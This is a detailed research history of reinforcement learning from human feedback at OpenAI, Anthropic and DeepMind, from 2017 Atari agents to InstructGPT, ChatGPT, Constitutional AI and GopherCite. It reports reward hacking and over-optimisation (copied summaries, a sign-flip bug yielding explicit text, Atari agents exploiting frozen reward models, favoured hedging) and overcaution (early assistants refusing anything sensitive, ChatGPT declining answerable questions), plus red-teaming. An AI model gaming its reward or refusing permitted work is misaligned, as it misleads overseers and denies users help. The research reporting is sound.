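Labellers preferred the trained model's copied summaries to summaries written by people for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But they chose the first three sentences of the source, which one line of code can extract, over the model's summary 55 per cent of the time for Reddit and 60 per cent for news.

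Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was that they had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the copying model's were accurate 26 and 29 times. A model trained only to imitate human summaries managed 8 and 19, often because it mixed up names. The second explanation concerned human judgement, which had also been the problem with the robot hand in 2017. Some labellers probably checked whether a summary was copied because this was quicker than judging whether it was good. On the Reddit task, the researchers picked the same summary as each other about 61 per cent of the time but agreed with the labellers only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

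The researchers blamed poor data quality, made worse by the way they had collected the labels. As in 2017, people judged new samples while the policy was still training. By the time Scale's checks identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. A bug in any part of the system also stopped everything else. The team decided to collect future labels in large batches and check each one before training on it.

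In one training run, a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers liked least. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and found the problem only after the run had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested letting any labeller halt the training, as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

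### Better summaries and an overused reward model

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described most machine-learning work as building a very simple version of a system, finding out what goes wrong, fixing the problems and scaling the system up. The next paper followed this pattern. Irving had left for DeepMind by then, and Christiano led the team.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained only on Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers then compared summaries in pairs, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. This fixed the earlier disagreement between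 labellers and researchers, who now agreed 77 per cent of the time, at least as often as researchers agreed with each other.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

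The gap between 61 and 43 per cent doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better data. Reddit users wrote their summaries quickly, whereas the labels took thousands of hours of paid work and much of the researchers' own time. The team could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate.

The team also tested what happens when a policy is trained too hard against a learned reward. They took an earlier version of the reward model and trained several policies against it, varying the KL penalty so that some could drift much further than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, labellers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and the summaries began to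 get worse. At the extreme, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Researchers call this effect over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law. As with the Atari agents that got no fresh comparisons, the problem grows as the policy moves away from the samples that the reward model learned from. The KL penalty reduces over-optimisation by limiting how far the policy moves, but someone has to choose β, and only fresh human judgements can show whether the choice was right. Simpler rewards had the same problem. When the team optimised for ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

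One of the reward model's mistakes was a bias towards longer summaries. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

### InstructGPT

Christiano thought the summarisation result looked ready for use in products. Some of his team began applying the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI was selling to developers. Ryan Lowe eventually led this work.

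GPT-3 was awkward to use because it had learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to make GPT-3 do what people asked. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

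About 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, supplied the human data. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the rest from the contractors themselves. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers collected for this set. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
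3. The policy practised on 31,000 customer prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers and PPO adjusting the policy.

Ranking produced many comparisons with little effort, since an ordering of four answers contains six pairs and an ordering of nine contains 36. But these pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted. It learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new ones poorly. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

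The team also found that the third step made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A larger KL penalty did not fully restore the lost ability, and it lowered the reward. Mixing in some of the original pretraining worked better, which gave the full objective:

average of [ r − β × log(π / π₀) ] + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

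The first part is the penalised reward from 2019, with the supervised model as the starting point π₀. The second part, weighted by γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. This repaired most of the damage, but not all.

In the best-known result, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text.

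GPT-3 knew at least as much as the small model and already had most of the relevant abilities, but it did not reliably use them to answer requests. A little training made a large difference. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model, which was a commercial argument for a method that Christiano had developed for safety research.

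Imitation accounted for some of the improvement, because labellers rated the supervised model well above GPT-3 even before any reinforcement learning. InstructGPT beat the supervised model in 73 per cent of comparisons, so the later steps also added a good deal.

Many of InstructGPT's failures came from what the labellers had rewarded. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because they had told labellers to reward humility. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, and discussed various theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

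The researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps its willingness to follow harmful instructions. They had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Because training had made the model more obedient, it produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and much more when asked to be toxic. Without either request, it produced about the same amount.

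Ouyang and his co-authors also acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. A separate group who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the contractors did, so the model had not just learned the contractors' quirks.

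### What OpenAI kept from 2017 and what it added

The InstructGPT paper traces RLHF to work on simulated robots and Atari games by Christiano and colleagues and by later researchers. OpenAI kept the core of the method when it moved to language, but changed much of the rest.

| | Element | 2017 agents | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Human comparisons | Pairs of video clips | Best of four texts (2019), pairs (2020), rankings of four to nine (2022) |
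| Kept | Reward model | Neural network fitted to the comparisons | The same, built from a language model |
| Kept | Reinforcement learning | A2C and TRPO | PPO |
| New | Pretrained start | None; agents began by moving at random | GPT-2 or GPT-3 |
| New | KL penalty | None | Charge for drifting from the starting model |
| New | Demonstrations first | None | Optional in 2019, standard in 2020 and 2022 |
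| New | Whole answers judged | A reward for every step, added up over a clip | One reward for the complete answer |
| New | Labels in batches | Labels requested throughout training | Both approaches in 2019, mainly batches afterwards |

With people judging whole answers, OpenAI no longer had to assume that they add up rewards step by step. A reward model for text scores the complete answer, and the formula only compares two such scores. The formula still depends on the assumption that one number can capture how good an answer is.

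The move to batches is more surprising, because the Atari agents had done badly when the team collected all the comparisons at the start. Language models did better with this approach. In 2019, it worked as well as continuous labelling on the style tasks, but for summaries people preferred the model trained with continuous labelling about two times in three. Pretraining and the KL penalty probably explain why batches could work, since a pretrained language model writes recognisable answers from the start and the penalty keeps its output close to them. Later teams could also collect a new batch of comparisons using the improved policy's answers.

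Fewer of the 2017 authors took part as the work went on:

- Brown, Amodei and Christiano signed the 2019 paper.
- Amodei and Christiano signed the 2020 paper, which also thanks Brown for helping to train the pretrained models.
- Christiano and Leike signed the InstructGPT paper in 2022. Christiano had left OpenAI by then, and Leike had taken over his team.

DeepMind's Martic and Legg signed none of them.

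### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it trained the model using "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

The main difference from InstructGPT was that the new data consisted of conversations. For the supervised step, human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted into the same format. For the reward model, trainers chatted with the system. OpenAI then picked one of the system's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It used PPO to train the policy on the resulting reward, and repeated the process several times.

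The announcement gives no model size, number of labels or comparison with earlier models, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's quality. Christiano thought that imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Of the six 2017 authors, only Leike is among the dozens of people thanked in the announcement. Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the inventor of PPO, is listed first.

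OpenAI listed several faults in ChatGPT that it had reason to expect from its earlier papers. ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases. The company attributed this partly to trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation, citing the 2020 summarisation paper. ChatGPT also sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. OpenAI said this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

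## How did Anthropic take up the method and change it?

Anthropic began publishing on assistants about a year before ChatGPT came out. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted to build a text-based assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, which was their working definition of an aligned AI. They studied language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They did not yet use reinforcement learning, because they first wanted to know how far simpler methods could go and when it helped to train a model on people's preferences.

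The simplest method was a long prompt. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, and put them in front of every request. The models continued in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to do harm, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

A prompt that long takes up much of the text a model can handle at once. The team therefore trained models to make nearly the same predictions without the conversations as with them, a method they called context distillation. Anthropic's first RLHF experiments later started from a distilled model, whereas OpenAI used a model trained to imitate human-written answers.

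The team then compared models trained on preferences with models trained to imitate good examples. The preference-trained models did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging the summaries in OpenAI's 2020 dataset, and about as well on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a Python function passes its tests.

### Pretraining on other people's votes

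Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model. Askell and colleagues trained it with this loss, which they credited to the 2017 paper:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

Here r_good is the score of the answer people preferred, and r_bad is the score of the other. This is the 2017 formula rewritten for two whole answers, without the allowance for people choosing at random.

Human comparisons are expensive, so the team looked for preferences that people had already expressed for other reasons. They found three sources:

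- On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, users vote on answers. The team paired answers with different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.
- On Reddit, users vote on comments. Pairs of comments on the same post gave another 1.1 million.
- On Wikipedia, editors undo vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalised text, which gave 1.4 million pairs.

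The team trained the reward model on these pairs after ordinary pretraining and before using any comparisons made specifically to train it. They called this stage preference model pretraining. Together, the three sources contained more than a hundred times as many comparisons as OpenAI had released with its summarisation paper.

The extra stage helped most when later data was scarce. With only 500 pairs to learn from afterwards, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. The extra stage helped even when the later task had little to do with the websites, such as judging summaries after training on Stack Exchange.

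When the extra training stage used the preference loss alone, the model often did worse later than it did without the stage. The team suspected that the model had picked up trivial signs of quality, such as length, and solved the problem by also training it to predict the text of the better answer.

The team also put a label in front of each answer, because a model that has learned exactly how Stack Exchange users rank answers may have to unlearn that ranking for a new task. They trained the model to prefer a good answer labelled "good" to the same answer labelled "bad", and the reverse for a poor answer. This raised accuracy on later tasks by about 5 per cent with 500 pairs and 2 per cent with 5,000.

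### Separate workers' tasks for help and harm

Anthropic added reinforcement learning in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. For their paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired workers through the online platforms MTurk and Upwork to chat with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, the worker picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

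The workers had two different tasks. In one, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, which researchers call red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, for instance by helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The team collected the comparisons in three stages:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
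|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Unlike OpenAI's summarisation team, Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by how well they wrote instead of how they judged. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent at OpenAI. Bai and colleagues hoped a larger and more varied dataset would make up for the lower agreement.

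Anthropic's researchers followed OpenAI's 2020 method for training, including PPO, but gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001. That was a hundredth of the weight OpenAI had used for news summaries in 2019. Since the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, the penalty was less than 0.1. Under the reward model's formula, a difference in score of 0.1 between two replies means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

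The workers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and his co-authors warned against reading much into this, because many of the writers' questions were easy. They also tested whether RLHF damages a model's other abilities, as it had with InstructGPT. RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples and did about as well as before when given some.

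Honesty improved less reliably. The team had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections with the wrong number of electors well above a reply admitting that the assistant could not explain them. As with the robot hand in 2017, the training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges. Bai and his colleagues concluded that human feedback may be the wrong tool for goals where human judgement is not the best source of information.

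### When the two goals conflict

The team kept the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separate, which let it measure how far the two goals conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness picked the less harmful reply much less often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and one trained only on harmlessness was also much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. Each had learned something close to the opposite of the other goal. The goals conflict when someone asks for help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, because a helpful reply would also be a harmful one.

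A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn both goals, and larger models did this better. When the team made the harmlessness data count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model but only 1.5 per cent in the largest.

Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their own instructions. A policy could score well on a harmful request just by saying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being useful. Because the red-teaming workers always picked the more harmful reply, their conversations kept getting worse, and the data contained hardly any examples of a very good response to a harmful request. Such a response might explain the objection and try to talk the person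 out of the plan, which the team called "hostage negotiation".

Anthropic's researchers partly remedied the conflict by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests. Some of the conflict came from the way they had collected their data, so they recommended that other teams ask workers to pick the better reply in both tasks, though they expected a real conflict to remain.

### Reward and distance from the starting model

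Bai and colleagues also found a regularity in how RLHF changes a model. Over much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

reward gain ≈ c × √KL

The constant c depends on the models used. If a policy has gained 1 point of reward at a divergence of 4, it should have gained 2 points at a divergence of 16. Each further point requires a larger move away from the starting model.

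Their explanation treats RLHF as a small change to the starting model. Call the size of this change δ.

1. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive for a change in any direction. It therefore starts out flat, like the bottom of a bowl, and grows with δ².
2. Nobody had trained the starting model to earn this reward, so it is not already at a peak. A small step in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to δ.
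3. If the reward grows with δ and the divergence with δ², the reward grows with the square root of the divergence.

Because the formula fitted for so long, most of RLHF seems to stay within the range of small changes to the model. The researchers noticed a similar curve in OpenAI's 2020 results for a method without reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. They wondered whether RLHF, too, mostly selects from what a model can already do, and whether a departure from the formula would reveal new skills, though they called the question "perhaps ill-defined".

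To test for over-optimisation, the team split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust. The test cannot detect mistakes that both halves of the data share.

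### Fresh comparisons every week

The reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. Bai and colleagues therefore had the workers compare replies from their best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and new policies on the combined data. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, so the researchers kept several versions in use at once to keep the data varied.

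In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained only on early comparisons ended up in endless Pong rallies, and concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning". Anthropic's weekly refresh served the same purpose, but Anthropic trained its models from scratch each time, while the 2017 system continuously updated one agent.

Training without fresh comparisons also did less harm than in the 2017 project. Anthropic's models improved a good deal with a fixed set of comparisons, and they did nothing as strange as the Pong rallies. The KL penalty can hardly explain this, because its weight was so small. The main reason is probably that training started from a pretrained model, and PPO's small steps probably helped.

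To check that fresh data was better and not just more plentiful, the team trained two assistants for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second. This shows that comparisons of better replies are more useful, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because a third of the second assistant's data came from the best-of-several method. The team also thought that its workers had probably become better judges during the project.

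Better replies were also harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted workers' choices 74 per cent of the time for replies from the first stage, 70 per cent for the second and 67 per cent for the third.

### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human judges with a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that they wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests but explain why. They also objected that nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and work out their overall effect. People could at least read a short list of written principles, which the team called a constitution, and the team could change it without collecting new labels.

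The method starts with an assistant trained through RLHF only to be helpful, which therefore complies with most harmful requests. Training then has five steps.

1. **Critique and revision.** The assistant answers a harmful request. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then prompt it to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally they prompt it to rewrite the answer, and it advises against the idea. The assistant does this four times for each of 182,831 requests, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
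2. **Supervised training.** A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.
3. **AI comparisons.** The model from step 2 writes two answers to each harmful request. Another language model, the feedback model, judges which is less harmful according to a written principle.
4. **Reward model.** A reward model learns from these 182,831 AI comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
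5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 2 practises against the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

The critiques in step 1 were often inaccurate. One chain began with a question about stealing from a grocery store, and by the fourth round the model's critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no one had mentioned children. The first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content. Asking large models for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well, but the researchers kept the critiques because they made the process easier to follow.

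Step 3 turns a comparison into a multiple-choice question. For the wifi request, the prompt to the feedback model would contain the user's message, followed by a principle and two possible responses. Under one of the actual principles, the model has to pick the less harmful response, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Option A might name a hacking app, and option B might decline and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. The prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "The answer is:".

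The researchers look at the probability the feedback model gives to each option as the next piece of text, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Suppose it gives 0.06 to A and 0.24 to B, with the rest going to other continuations. The researchers scale these to add up to 1 and use the results, 0.2 and 0.8, as the label. In the 2017 loss, these numbers would replace μ, the person's answer. The reward model fits this label best when B scores 1.39 points more than A, because exp(1.39) is about 4 and 0.8 is four times 0.2. A label of 0 and 1 would keep pushing the scores apart. Graded labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1.

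In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It then usually assigned almost all the probability to one option, which made the trained assistant's responses more extreme. The team therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. The assistant trained this way was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

Once the labels existed, training went on exactly as in RLHF:

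| Component | 2017 agents | Anthropic, April 2022 | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of harm | No separate judgement | People | A language model with written principles |
| Judge of everything else | People | People | People |
| Form of the judgement | Comparison of two clips | Comparison of two replies | Comparison of two replies |
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model |
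| Training of the policy | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

People also wrote the principles, the worked examples shown to the feedback model and 42,496 of the harmful requests. The helpful assistant that wrote the revisions had been trained on human comparisons.

Human workers who compared the resulting assistants in conversation judged the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive. However, Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions had probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from better instructions rather than the switch to an AI judge, and the experiment cannot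 separate the two.

Over-optimisation also remained a problem. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. The team reduced the harshness by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers. With human labels, a similar change would have meant collecting new data. The researchers warned that this convenience also meant developers could train and release a system that few people had observed.

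### How much came from the 2017 project?

Citations trace Anthropic's method back to the 2017 paper, though not consistently. Askell and colleagues took their preference loss from it, and Bai and colleagues cited it for RLHF when they described Constitutional AI as an extension of that method. The April 2022 paper, Anthropic's main account of RLHF, does not cite the 2017 paper. For that work, Anthropic's researchers took their training setup from OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. They also kept its use of the reward model's raw score as the reward, for which they saw "no good reason" beyond precedent and simplicity.

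People connect the projects more directly. Amodei and Brown co-wrote all three Anthropic papers, and Amodei is the only person who also co-wrote the 2017 paper and OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers. In April 2022 he led the building and testing of the reinforcement learning infrastructure, while Brown led the engineering, including the design of the reinforcement learning systems. Christiano and Leike, who worked elsewhere, commented on the draft. Christiano appears in the acknowledgements of all three papers, and Leike appears in those of the first two.

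Neither Amodei nor Brown led the research, however. Jared Kaplan conceived and led the first two projects and developed the main ideas of Constitutional AI in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments. None of these four had worked on the 2017 paper.

Anthropic used OpenAI's published comparisons of summaries in its experiments, but the papers do not document any shared code. Two Anthropic researchers, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, built the training infrastructure and implemented PPO. The papers also do not record who first proposed using RLHF at Anthropic, or whether anyone seriously considered another method of training on preferences.

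AI feedback derives only partly from the 2017 method, which had no AI judge and no written principles. Bai and colleagues connected their approach to 2018 proposals for amplification and debate, both of which Christiano and Amodei had co-written. They also cited very similar methods of critique and revision in other recent work, including a 2022 paper on self-critiquing models by William Saunders, Leike and others.

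## How did the method develop inside DeepMind and reach Gemini?

In November 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind published the follow-up that Leike had said was under way. Borja Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations by a skilled player to the 2017 method and tried the combination on nine Atari games. Ibarz, Tobias Pohlen, Leike and Legg worked at DeepMind, and Amodei and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI. Leike, Legg and Amodei were among the six 2017 authors.

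### Showing the agent how to play

In a game where random play achieves nothing, a person comparing clips of an untrained agent has little reason to prefer one over another. Ibarz and colleagues also thought comparisons were a slow way to communicate, since a person choosing between two clips conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

They therefore used recordings of an expert game tester, who had played three to nine rounds of each game. The agent first learned to imitate the tester's moves. A judge then compared clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned from these comparisons using the 2017 formula. The agent trained on the predicted reward, while part of its training objective still favoured the tester's moves. In one version, a program also paired each early clip of the agent with a clip of the tester and marked the tester's as better. That added up to 1,000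 comparisons and required no human time.

The team also changed the learning algorithm to deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. It dropped the 2017 ensemble of three reward models because choosing clips the models disagreed on had worked no better than choosing clips at random.

A simulated judge like the one used in 2017 made most of the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent is unlikely to score by chance. In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

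The table gives average scores for the tester and for two kinds of agent. Both kinds learned from the demonstrations, but one then used the learned reward (with the automatic comparisons) and the other used the true score.

| Game | Tester | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
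| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The researchers called the Pong and Enduro results superhuman. Most of the other results were far below the tester's. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the extra time it could spend shooting was worth more than the small penalty for ending the game.

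In some runs, contractors replaced the simulated judge. They did better than it only in BeamRider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Such hints had helped the Ant robot and the Enduro driver in 2017, but in 2018 they produced what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. These results suggest that the 2017 successes owed more to luck with two tasks than to a general advantage of human judges.

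### Freezing the reward model

The endless Pong rallies of 2017 came from a reward model trained only on early, unskilled play. Ibarz and colleagues tested better-trained reward models, which had received comparisons throughout a run. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. Human error cannot explain this, because the simulated judge had made the comparisons. The researchers pointed to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but less exactly over 25, and an agent could collect reward that arrived at slightly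 the wrong moment.

When the judge kept giving feedback throughout training, performance sometimes dipped temporarily, but the team found no lasting reward hacking and concluded that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari games. That conclusion applies to tricks that a judge can spot in a clip of under two seconds. The frozen models may also have been easier to exploit without an ensemble, since averaging several reward models prevented similar failures in later experiments by McKinney and colleagues.

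### Quotations for the judge

DeepMind published a research agenda based on reward modelling in the same month, but the method did not appear in its question-answering systems until 2022. By then Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained one such system, GopherCite, from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Their paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), came out in March, the same month as InstructGPT.

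As with the robot hand in 2017, a person who reads a fluent answer to an unfamiliar question may approve of something that only looks right. GopherCite addressed this weakness by requiring the model to back each answer with a quotation. The system sent the question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to the model, which wrote an answer, the title of a page and a passage from it. A program restricted the passage to text that appeared word for word in the source.

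Paid raters saw a question and two such answers. They marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the better one. The team accepted only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85 per cent of test items. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the choice and the marks. The model received the same quotations as the raters, not the full pages, so it had no information that they lacked.

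Menick and colleagues used this reward model in three ways:

- **Reranking:** the system wrote up to 64 answers and returned the one with the highest score.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the policy trained against the score with A2C, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, and a KL penalty.
- **Declining:** the system replied "I don't know" when the best score fell below a threshold.

The main measure was the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The team tested the model on short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and on requests for simple explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5).

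| Model | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain came from using the reward model to rerank answers, and less came from reinforcement learning. Reranking raised the supervised model's score on Natural Questions by about 30 points, while reinforcement learning without reranking raised it by about 10. With reranking, reinforcement learning helped on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions, though each test had only about 120 questions and a margin of error of six or seven points. The drawback of reranking is that the system has to write dozens of answers to deliver one.

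Reference answers written by people scored 83.5 per cent on Natural Questions. When GopherCite declined the 30 per cent of questions with the lowest scores, it got above 90 per cent on the rest of Natural Questions and above 80 per cent on the rest of ELI5.

None of this made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that invite false answers. A quotation can support a false claim, for instance when it comes from a page describing a fictional world. The raters could now check whether a source supported the answer, but they still had to trust the source.

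In the GopherCite paper, Menick and colleagues wrote that they followed the 2017 pipeline "with a few small differences". They also named OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers as models, and added that other researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, could hold a conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The team built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and it could search the web and show its evidence. Irving was one of the project's three supervisors. The team chose dialogue partly to gain experience for the longer-term aim of having AI systems help people judge other AI systems by discussing or debating the evidence.

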